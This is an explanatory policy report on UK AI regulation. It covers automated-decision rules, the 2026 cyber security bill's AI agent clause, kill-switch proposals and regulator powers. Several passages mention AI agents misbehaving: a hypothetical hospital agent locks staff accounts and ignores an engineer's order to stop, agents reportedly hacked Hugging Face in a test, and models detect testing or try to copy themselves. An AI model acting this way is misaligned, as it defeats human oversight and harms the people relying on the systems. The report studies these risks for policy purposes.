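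In its answer on partly automated decisions, the government underestimated how much people defer to computers. In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters because faulty accounting software showed money missing from their branches. People decided to prosecute, so rules limited to fully automated decisions would not have helped.

JUSTICE and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had Horizon in mind when they backed the most ambitious amendments in March 2024. *Safe, Responsible and Transparent Automated Decision Making in the Public Sector* (JUSTICE and Public Law Project, 2024) supports a due regard duty, tabled by Clement-Jones, that would have incorporated the white paper's five principles. Clark's committee had wanted a duty on regulators only, but this one would also have covered public bodies that used automated systems, their contractors, and others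 using public bodies' data. All of them would have had to take proper account of the need to use the systems responsibly and minimise harm, with further duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The duty would have applied to partly automated decisions and to systems that used no personal data. Public bodies would also have had to carry out algorithmic impact assessments, an idea from Canada, under rules set by ministers. A council that wanted to use software to pick out families for fraud checks would first have had to look for likely errors and bias, and a court could have intervened if the council ignored the duty. The woman who was refused a loan would probably have gained nothing, because the duty did not cover ordinary private lenders.

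A separate amendment would have required public bodies to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form for publishing what an algorithm does and why an organisation uses it. The government had launched the standard in November 2021 with no legal duty to use it. By March 2024 public bodies had published only seven records, and JUSTICE and Public Law Project noted that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions had never submitted one. Clement-Jones also tabled weaker versions. The mildest let ministers keep reporting voluntary if they explained why to Parliament every six months.

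Camrose rejected all of them. Ministers had announced in February that government departments would have to use the standard, and he said putting it into law too early could make it harder to adapt. He also argued that the white paper's principles already worked through existing regulators and laws. Clement-Jones called this the "St Augustine approach to regulation", meaning that ministers always wanted rules later. When he asked who would make departments comply, Camrose admitted he did not know. Two days later Camrose said the government would check compliance, but his April letter still described use of the standard as a requirement of government policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

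Clement-Jones withdrew the transparency amendment, and peers did not press the others. This was a minor setback, because peers do not vote at that type of committee and usually bring contested amendments back at report stage. However, the DPDI Bill never reached that stage in the Lords.

### Whether a data bill could reach frontier models

The DPDI Bill had advantages as a vehicle for regulating AI. It was already halfway through Parliament, ministers wanted it to pass, and they had arranged in April 2023 to carry it over into the next session. It also covered an unusually wide range of subjects, including digital identity, nuisance calls, the registration of births and deaths, a map of underground pipes, and proposed powers to look into benefit claimants' bank accounts.

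The bill's long title, which lists its purposes, was still mostly about information. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill 2022-23* shows that it began with the processing of "information relating to identified or identifiable living individuals". Duties based on personal data would have fitted within that title. Parliament could have required developers of large models to publish what personal data they had trained on, assess the risks to the people whose data they planned to use before training, and give the ICO evidence on request. If a model had memorised people's details, the existing duty to keep personal data secure might also have applied to its weights.

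These duties would have supported only a few of the later Seoul commitments. A developer could document every name in its training data without finding out whether its model could plan a cyber-attack. A rule giving AISI access to models before release would have concerned their abilities, regardless of whose data they contained. So would a power to stop a launch when no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold. MPs would have struggled to show that either measure belonged in the bill, and the ICO would have been an odd choice to enforce them because it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or in systems that escape human control.

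Peers might still have tried to amend the bill to regulate AI, since the Lords decide for themselves whether an amendment is within a bill's scope. They did debate a duty that applied to systems using no personal data. But the government could have used its Commons majority to remove any such amendment.

Parliament also had less time to add AI duties to the bill than it seemed. The bill finished its Commons stages on 29 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. It entered the Lords the following week, and peers were still examining it in committee in April 2024. It fell in the wash-up in May, and duties on frontier developers would have made it even less likely to survive.

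The bill was a reasonable place for rules on automated decisions and the public sector's use of AI, and campaigners were right to try to add them. A short bill written specifically for the summit commitments would have been better for those, even if it had to be drafted from scratch.

### What survived in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Labour introduced a successor, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, in the Lords on 23 October 2024. Baroness Jones, who in opposition had called clause 14 regulation "by the backdoor", moved the new bill's second reading as a minister that November. Clement-Jones said in a speech that its clause on automated decisions was very similar to the old bill's (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*).

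Clifford Chance's comparison shows that Labour kept the looser rules on automated decisions but dropped most of the changes to organisations' internal safeguards.

| DPDI Bill proposal | In the successor bill? |
|---|---|
| Allow most significant automated decisions, with safeguards | Yes |
| Replace impact assessments and make consulting the ICO optional | No |
| Replace data protection officers with senior managers | No |
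| Let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities | No |
| Make the regulator consider innovation and competition | Yes, along with children's lower awareness of risks |
| Let the regulator demand documents, reports and interviews | Yes |
| Change the definition of personal data | No |

The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore got part of what it had asked for. Clifford Chance thought Labour dropped these proposals mostly to protect the EU's adequacy decision, so impact assessments may have survived more because of European law than because of campaigning.

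The final wording on automated decisions was also somewhat safer than the DPDI Bill's. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires an organisation to inform people about significant automated decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Ministers can add to these four safeguards, or say that a particular measure does not satisfy them, but they cannot amend the safeguards themselves. This answers much of the objection to letting ministers "vary" the safeguards.

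Ministers can still decide what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, if both Houses approve. If they declared that refusing a small loan had no significant effect, the applicant in the example would lose all four safeguards without any change to the list. The police have more freedom than a lender because they can set the safeguards aside for reasons such as preventing crime or protecting national security, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

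Opinion on the new bill divided much as before. The ICO welcomed it as "a positive package of reform" in its *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill*. Open Rights Group said in *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* that it gave companies more power to use automated decisions and weakened people's rights. One amendment in the Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have deleted the clause. Another would have given ministers six months to define meaningful human involvement or explain why no definition was needed, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The clause stayed, and section 80 allows but does not require ministers to write a definition.

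The biggest dispute was over how developers train their models. The DPO Centre's *House of Lords push back on DUA Bill amendments* reports that on 12 May 2025, peers voted by 272 to 125 for Kidron's amendment requiring AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government overturned it. The DPO Centre's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* says peers eventually accepted a promise that ministers would publish a report on AI and copyright within nine months of the bill becoming law. The amendment would have put a direct duty on AI developers, and it had little to do with personal data. This suggests that a determined House of Lords can add rules to a data bill that go well beyond data protection, but cannot make the government accept them.

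The bill became law in June 2025, almost three years after ministers introduced the first DPDI Bill. The new rules on automated decisions began on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Most of the other data protection changes, including the regulator's wider enforcement powers, took effect that day, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Since 19 June organisations have had to follow new rules on handling complaints about their use of personal data.

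The Act gives British organisations "significantly more latitude" to reuse personal data in training AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, which calls the reforms the most material departure from the EU's data protection rules since Brexit. Much of the protection for people refused a loan or a job by software now depends on how the ICO interprets the safeguards. The ICO began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026, nearly two months after the rules came into force.

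## What does the 2026 cyber security bill do about AI?

In October 2026 ministers proposed adding AI rules to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects the computer systems behind services such as hospitals, electricity and water. Parliament was already considering the bill, and campaigners had earlier tried to add AI rules to the DPDI Bill in the same way. The ministers' amendment covers an AI system escaping human control, one of the dangers governments discussed at Bletchley, but only where this may have compromised systems that the bill protects.

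### What the bill covers

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which came from EU law. According to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a memorandum to a Lords committee from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers lost the power to update these regulations when Parliament repealed the law behind Britain's EU membership. The 2018 rules apply to operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. The bill adds four groups:

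- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner
- companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity use by consumer appliances
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems
- critical suppliers, which a regulator can designate if a failure in their systems could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life

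Ministers could add other activities later through secondary legislation, but only those essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. Most businesses that use AI would therefore have no duties under the bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes peers' proposals to extend the bill to food production, large retailers, the space industry and political parties. Baroness Kidron also proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services, to find out whether ministers thought the bill already covered chatbots.

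An organisation covered by the bill would have to send its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours of learning about it, and a full report within 72 hours. The duty would include successful attacks that had not yet disrupted anything. Later regulations could set fines of up to £17 million or 10% of a company's annual turnover, whichever was higher.

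### The AI agent clause

Ministers announced their plans for AI on 12 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that Britain could not rely only on AI developers to assess and manage the risks of their technology. The same day, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to explore changes to the cyber security bill that would protect hospitals and utilities from autonomous systems that evade human oversight. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses.

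The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords agreed it on 26 October. It concerns AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision. Under the new clause, later regulations could give ministers functions where a protected system is compromised and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The regulations could let ministers inspect, test, demand information and impose penalties.

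Because the clause uses the words "may be due to", ministers would not have to prove first that an agent was out of control. Investigators may need to examine an agent before they can establish the cause, for instance if it has deleted its own records or nobody can explain why it acted as it did. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the purpose is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, so the clause is closer to the law on investigating air accidents than to a system for licensing aircraft.

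The clause creates no duties by itself, and it leaves important definitions to the regulations, which could greatly affect what it covers. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an email, and a hospital's AI agent reads them and shuts down a server. The hospital has lost control of the agent, but the agent is following a human's instructions. A narrow definition would exclude this incident, although the ordinary reporting rules would still apply. Ministers must consult before making the regulations, and Parliament must vote on them.

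### An AI agent disrupts a hospital

In a hypothetical case, a hospital trust pays a large IT company to manage its appointments and patient records. The company uses an AI agent built on an American developer's model. One night the agent decides that staff accounts are slowing its work and locks them. It keeps working after an engineer tells it to stop, and the hospital cancels two days of operations.

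Problems at a supplier have already caused this kind of damage without AI. DSIT cites a 2024 ransomware attack on an NHS supplier that led to the postponement of more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures.

If the bill were in force, the organisations would have these duties:

| Organisation | What it would owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital trust | A first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | Its regulator and the NCSC |
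| IT company | The same two reports | The Information Commission and the NCSC |
| IT company, after its full report | Details of the incident, and updates as it develops | Customers likely to have suffered from it, including the trust |
| Model developer | Nothing, unless a regulator or new regulations bring it into scope | – |
| Anyone covered by future AI regulations | Possibly access for inspection, tests or information | Ministers |

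Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, raised a similar case in committee in February, asking whether a hospital trust must report an incident at its managed service provider or whether only the provider must (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). In the example, both would have to report it, because the incident seriously disrupted the trust's own service as well as the provider's.

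The answer depends on the supplier. The rules for managed service providers focus on large and medium-sized companies, so a small start-up running the same agent might not have to report. Kidron proposed an exception for small providers whose services pose a disproportionate risk. Providers controlled by public authorities would also fall outside these rules because they already have to follow the government's cyber security strategy, as a minister explained in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*.

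Patients would receive no notice under the bill because its duty to warn customers covers digital services, managed service providers and data centres, but not hospitals.

The trust and the IT company would therefore have to report at once, but the developer, which knows most about the model, would have no automatic duty to explain what went wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained of the same imbalance in AI law generally. The AI clause could correct this if the regulations let ministers demand the developer's records and test results.

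### Could a developer be a critical supplier?

Smith argued that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, including one built on downloadable weights, the developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. Some developers could, but such use would not be enough on its own to bring a developer within the bill.

A regulator could designate a company only if it supplies goods or services to a provider of essential or digital services and relies on its own network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of causing disruption that would be likely to do serious damage to the economy or to daily life in at least part of the UK.

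A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access directly to an electricity network could meet this test if the network depended on the model to keep the power on. A developer whose model only helps the network's staff write emails would not, because losing it would only be an inconvenience. If the network downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, a failure at the developer would probably not affect the network.

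In the hospital example, the American developer supplies the IT company, not the trust. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed covering businesses that supply an essential service "through one or more intermediaries". They said this would let regulators deal with dependencies beyond immediate contractual suppliers. Even without the amendment, a regulator might reach the developer through its contract with the IT company, because the test also covers suppliers to managed service providers. But the regulator would have to show that a failure at the developer could cause disruption on the required scale.

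Ministers could also take a second, broader route and make regulations imposing duties on anyone who provides an "activity-critical supply", which means goods or services without which an essential activity would be at risk of disruption. The supplier would not need to be established in Britain and could be an AI developer several contracts away from a hospital, so Smith was right that the bill could extend to foreign AI companies. But no developer would become a critical supplier automatically, and any duty would have to be connected to an essential activity in the UK.

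### What the bill leaves out

A developer could release an untested frontier model in Britain without breaching any duty in the bill. The AI clause would not apply if the model could teach someone to make a pathogen, because that would not compromise a protected computer system. If an agent emptied its owner's bank account from a home laptop, the clause would apply only if the agent had also compromised a protected system. The clause would not enforce the Seoul commitments, because it does not require companies to publish a safety framework, set thresholds or give AISI access before release.

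On 12 October Narayan asked developers to do more than the bill would require. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he said. Sixteen companies had promised almost the same thing at Seoul, and ministers did not propose to make it law.

Kidron proposed a "red lines" amendment that would have required developers to show that their AI products could not do certain things, including evading shutdown, copying themselves in ways that threatened data, attacking critical infrastructure or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. AISI would have had to assess and approve each product before anyone could use it in the UK. The amendment covered only AI products that counted as digital services under the bill, so its scope depended on the answer to her earlier question about chatbots.

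The amendment would have been much stronger than any summit commitment, but it required something no developer could confidently provide. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one, because a better prompt or extra software might reveal the ability later. Read literally, the amendment could have kept nearly every advanced model off the British market. A duty to test for these abilities and report the results would have been easier to meet.

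Ministers proposed a different way to keep risky technology out of essential services. The "vendor-related directions" in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let them order organisations in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products if the use created a risk to national security. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers had adapted the idea from the powers used to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks, and would be able to keep the supplier's name secret.

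Such an order could apply to an AI model made anywhere, because it would bind the British customer. For example, a minister could tell electricity companies to remove a model that might sabotage their networks. The developer could still sell the same model to everyone else. The power would not cover an unsafe model that did not threaten national security.

### The proposed emergency shutdown power

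The best-known AI proposal for the bill was a "kill switch". UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) set out an earlier version in the Commons in June. Clement-Jones and Kidron then proposed a version in the Lords that would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems.

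A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a protected system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Such risks would have included large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to human life. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

The regulations would also have required data centres and AI companies to have equipment that could carry out a shutdown, maintain secure communications with ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. These preparations are the most useful part of the proposal, because a shutdown order would achieve little if nobody knew how to carry it out safely.

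Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The article also reported the view that Britain needed to depend less on foreign technology. In June, MPs had voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring a strategy on this dependence, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Valerie Vaz MP, 2026).

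A shutdown might itself do serious harm, since hospitals and banks may rely on the same data centre as the AI system. It might also fail to stop an agent running on servers abroad, unless the provider cooperated. These risks are reasons for the amendment's high threshold and rehearsals, but they also make a shutdown power a poor substitute for testing before release.

The government chose a power to investigate instead, alongside its planned emergency team for incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Peers defeated the government twice on the bill in October, but those votes were about regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

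### Late scrutiny and wide discretion

Smith's strongest criticism was about timing. The AI clause arrived at the last main stage for amendments in the Lords, four months after MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill. Peers had one week after its publication to decide on it, and neither House examined it line by line in committee. Smith said the Lords debate was probably the only real chance to scrutinise it, though MPs had another, limited opportunity when the bill returned to them in November.

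The wide discretion makes the late arrival worse, because Parliament was deciding whether to give ministers powers over AI companies before it knew which companies, incidents or tests the regulations would cover. The government had said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to apply them. Consultation may improve the regulations, but Parliament will not normally be able to amend them.

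Ministers have a reasonable argument for keeping the bill flexible. The 2018 regulations became outdated partly because no minister could change them without a new Act, and the behaviour of AI agents is changing faster than most cyber threats. DSIT also points out that regulations under the bill's general security powers must include a right of appeal if they allow fines. But ministers could have kept that flexibility while defining an AI agent in the bill, or limiting the clause to serious incidents.

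Other critics thought the bill too narrow. The Lords National Resilience Committee said in November that the bill would provide useful baseline requirements but "its scope is limited", and asked ministers to widen cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as narrower and less prescriptive than the EU's equivalent law. Baroness Neville-Jones, by contrast, wanted to narrow the definition of an incident from events "capable" of harming a system to those "likely" to harm it. That would spare companies some paperwork, but it could exclude the AI near misses that ministers now want to hear about.

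The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Once both Houses agree and the bill receives Royal Assent, ministers will still have to bring most of it into force through regulations.

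## What powers and money would regulators need?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers investigate some incidents involving AI agents, but a regulator that supervised AI more widely would need powers and staff that no British body has. Two reports describe most of what is missing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2023 report covers AI used at work, in banking and in public services, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November 2026 report covers frontier models.

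### Where regulation was missing in 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that finance and medicines had strong regulators, while nobody had overall responsibility for AI in recruitment, retail, or central government's benefits and tax work. Policing and education had a patchwork of overseers.

Regulators' powers varied just as much. To audit an AI system, a regulator has to see its code, its data and the equipment it runs on, but some regulators, such as those in education, could not compel organisations to hand over data. Some regulators had also warned ministers that they might have no legal basis for applying the white paper's principles.

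The institute asked the law firm AWO to work through three invented cases to find out what would happen to people harmed by AI. In the first, software manages workers' shifts. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data, such as a face or voice, for a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions advises benefits applicants through a chatbot. AWO assumed that the government's plans went ahead and that the DPDI Bill passed as drafted.

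| Question | Shift software | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation consider legal requirements in advance? | To a limited extent | To a medium extent | Hardly |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium chance | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove it? | Low to medium chance | Poor chance | Poor chance |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
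| Is it practical to use that right? | No | Yes | Yes |

The mortgage applicant does best because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the lender and the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints for free, without the applicant needing a lawyer. The worker has some of the same rights but would have to go to a court or an employment tribunal to enforce them. The benefits applicant can complain cheaply, but may never learn enough to know what to complain about.

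These ratings are lawyers' judgements about three cases, and Parliament later abandoned some of the DPDI Bill's changes. But AWO's main criticism, which did not depend on the bill, was that the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) had too little money, information and power to enforce the general law reliably, and had not always used the powers they had.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's remedies

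The institute supported a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the white paper's principles, but thought that, without further requirements, a regulator could meet the duty just by telling ministers it had considered the principles. It wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against fixed measures and publish the data behind their reports. It also wanted a formal process requiring ministers to respond when a regulator found a risk that nobody was managing.

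It also recommended that ministers explore a common set of powers for all regulators, including some that apply to developers before a product reaches the public. Most regulators can act only when somebody uses or sells a system. If the fault lies in a model that hundreds of businesses have built on, regulators may end up pursuing those businesses one by one.

For individuals, the institute proposed a pilot AI ombudsman. It would help to resolve complaints in sectors without a complaints service, send other people to the right regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. A "backstop regulator" linked to it could cover sectors that had no regulator. The institute wanted the ombudsman to represent the individual, whereas regulators have to balance several interests. An ombudsman in that role would struggle to rule on complaints as well, because a business has little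 reason to accept a decision from the other side's representative. The pilot would have to choose one role, but either would have helped the worker in AWO's first case.

The institute noted that regulating civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, roads and railways costs at least tens of millions of pounds a year for each. It expected AI to need funding on a similar scale, but did not give an exact figure. It also wanted money for trade unions, consumer groups and advice charities, which often hear about a problem before a regulator does.

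Regulators have since emphasised money more than powers. In February 2026 the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, they thought that the Equality Act already covered most discrimination by AI, but that they lacked the capacity to enforce it before somebody complained. They also confirmed that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product. More money would therefore help regulators act against a biased recruitment tool, but would not give anyone authority over a frontier model.

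### The ten gaps in the rules for frontier AI

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew up the fullest current list of gaps in the regulation of frontier models. The left-hand column below gives the ten gaps. The remedies beside them are illustrative and are not the committee's wording.

| Gap | What could fill it |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Limits set by Parliament or ministers |
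| 2. Legal powers for model access | A right for AISI or a regulator to test models |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Checks by approved outsiders |
| 4. Controls on training, internal use and containment | Safety rules that start before release |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | A duty to submit test results and explain why the model is safe enough |
| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | A deadline for telling a regulator |
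| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Orders to delay, limit or withdraw a model |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | Stricter approval before a company publishes a model's weights |
| 9. Liability and redress | Clear rules on who pays for harm |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | A safe way for staff to report danger |

Most of the other remedies depend on a limit for acceptable risk. Without one, a regulator cannot sensibly stop a model for being too dangerous. For industry, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a guideline that an activity should expose no member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death each year. It can use such a figure because factories and power stations have long accident records. Nobody has comparable records for models that might help to make a pathogen, so early AI thresholds would probably have to describe abilities instead,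 such as being able to give a beginner working instructions for making one.

### Demanding information and testing models

A power to demand information would be the cheapest to create and use. Officials could require a developer's test results, its records of incidents and its reasons for deciding that a model had not crossed a threshold. Ofcom already has a strong version of this power under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can make a social media company demonstrate in real time how its algorithms work, and a company that knowingly gives false answers commits a crime. The ICO can also demand information, but only about personal data. An Ofcom witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers over AI are "really at the deployment and use-case level", and that chatbots and image generators had raised cases at or beyond the edge of its responsibilities.

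This power can fail without anyone noticing. A regulator may collect thousands of pages and read few of them, and a developer may write blander internal risk assessments if it knows officials can see them. The documents would also attract thieves, because a report on how testers got dangerous biological advice out of a model is itself dangerous.

A right to test models would fill the second gap. The closest British example is the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control, a state laboratory within the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It tests batches of vaccines before doctors can use them, and its scientists know in advance what result each product must achieve. AISI has the facilities to test models but no set standard for them to pass. The Competition and Markets Authority can order the few technology companies it has designated as especially powerful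 to carry out a particular test, but only to protect competition.

An Act would have to define access. Otherwise, a developer could comply by giving AISI two days with an unfinished model. Testers need enough time, the version the company intends to release, and a copy with its safeguards switched off to learn what a criminal might get from it. Even then, tests that find no problems could create false confidence, because some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

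Testing just before release would also come too late for some dangers. A developer may use a new model internally for months, which is why the committee listed training and internal use as a separate gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test rather than after a launch. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read the letter to MPs in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

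The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) rules on genetically modified organisms could be a template for regulating AI systems that developers use internally. A laboratory must assess the risks, notify HSE before it begins, and use stronger containment for more dangerous organisms. Similar rules for AI might require a developer to disconnect a model from the internet during certain tests, though they would cover only work done in Britain.

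### Independent checks and incident reports

Independent checks would give a small regulator access to expertise it lacks. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to pay for a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert who investigates a particular problem. An AI regulator could do the same if it doubted a developer's claim that its safeguards worked.

A checker who wants to be hired again may be too lenient. The regulator should therefore choose the checker, as the FCA can, and charge the company. There may also be too few good checkers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that a young market in AI assurance could become a weak point if policymakers expected too much of it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee hopes that Britain can become a leading exporter of AI assurance, but a government that promotes the industry may be slow to admit that some of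 its firms do poor work.

Mandatory incident reports would show officials patterns that no single company can see. If three developers each found an agent trying to copy itself, each might treat it as an oddity. Organisations must already tell the ICO about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Employers must report certain dangerous near misses to HSE even if nobody is hurt. The cyber security bill would not give AI developers a general duty to report incidents.

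A vague definition of an incident would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, while a narrow one would exclude near misses. Companies may also hide mistakes if reporting them leads directly to a fine. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report honest errors and by keeping the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which looks for causes, separate from the regulator that punishes airlines.

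### Stopping a release and fining a company

Britain has two well-tested ways to stop something dangerous. The MHRA refuses to license a medicine until its maker has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks. An HSE inspector can visit a building site and immediately ban an activity that threatens serious injury, but the inspector must justify the ban, and the employer can appeal afterwards.

Both methods have drawbacks for frontier AI. Developers who had to prove that a model was safe might never be able to release one, for the reasons that made Kidron's "red lines" amendment so demanding. If the burden fell on officials to prove that it was dangerous, millions of people might be using the model before they finished.

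A fixed waiting period would be a reasonable compromise, and Britain already uses one for company takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government and wait for clearance. Ministers have 30 working days to clear the deal or begin a fuller assessment. A developer could likewise submit its evidence and launch at the end of the period unless the regulator explained why it needed more time.

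Thirty working days is a long time in this industry, so a shorter period might be enough for small updates. The wait should be longer before a company publishes a model's weights, because regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Similarly, ministers must consent before anyone releases a genetically modified organism into the environment.

Officials will sometimes block a safe model, which may delay a tool that helps hospitals or finds security flaws, and sometimes clear a dangerous one, whose developer will point to the clearance when something goes wrong. A regulator that expects more blame for clearing a dangerous model than for blocking a safe one will tend to be too cautious, so an Act should give developers a fast appeal and make the regulator publish its reasons where it safely can.

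Fines were not on the committee's list of gaps, but most of the other powers would be weak without them. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom's equivalent limit for online safety is £18 million or 10%. With a 10% limit, a developer with £10 billion in revenue could face a £1 billion fine, well above the £300 million in the earlier invented example. The fixed sum matters for a start-up with a powerful model but few sales, because a percentage of its turnover would be small.

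Regulators may find fines harder to collect than to impose. When Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its questions, the site refused to pay. A large AI developer with British staff and customers has more to lose by refusing.

### Whistleblowers and liability

Staff often know about a danger long before a regulator does. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reveal certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, including crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. If an employer sacks them for it, they can claim compensation.

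Whistleblowing law is poorly suited to the summit commitments. A developer that skips a test it promised at Seoul breaks no legal obligation, so to be protected, an employee who reports it would have to show that skipping the test endangered somebody. Making the promises legally binding would therefore protect more whistleblowers, even if Parliament did not change employment law.

Workers also need somewhere to report concerns. The law makes it easier for them to go to certain official bodies than to the press, but none of those bodies is responsible for the safety of frontier models. The FCA could be an example to follow here too. It takes confidential reports, and requires larger banks and insurers to set up internal reporting channels and make a senior director responsible for them.

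British whistleblower protection would still not cover many of the people who know most, because they work in California. An employee might also reveal details that help a thief or a weapon-maker, so the body receiving reports would need to handle them securely. Compensation also does not restore a whistleblower's career. Daniel Kokotajlo told MPs about pressure to soften public statements, and such pressure can silence people without anyone losing a job.

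techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* says the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's February 2024 report asked for a legal review of liability and for some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose penalties. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that letting large developers pass risk to smaller customers would be especially bad for Britain, because its AI companies mostly build products on models developed by others.

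One solution is to follow the law on self-driving cars. If such a car injures somebody, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. An equivalent for AI would be easiest where insurance is already normal, such as in hospitals. It would be much harder to decide who should pay when a criminal has removed the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Few companies could afford to publish their weights if developers always had to pay, but developers would have less reason to test their models before release if they never had to.

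### Which body should hold the powers

Ministers could leave AI to existing regulators and give them a duty to have regard to the white paper's principles. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the government says AISI complements these regulators with a deeper understanding of models before deployment. The regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 preferred better coordination to a single super-regulator, Computer Weekly reported. Four of them have worked together since 2020 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

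At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and a large company can exploit the differences between them. Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, argued that compulsory audits and legal routes for sharing information would stop companies from playing one regulator off against another. Lord Holmes's proposed AI Authority would be another way to coordinate them. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) cites 2025 research in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. Good coordination would help the worker in AWO's example, but it would not bring frontier models under regulation if none of these regulators has power over them.

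Parliament could instead turn AISI into the regulator. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argues for giving the institute a legal basis and the regulatory powers to address risks from the most advanced systems. This would be quick, because AISI already has the specialists and knows the developers. A state testing body can also work within a regulator, as the vaccine laboratory does within the MHRA.

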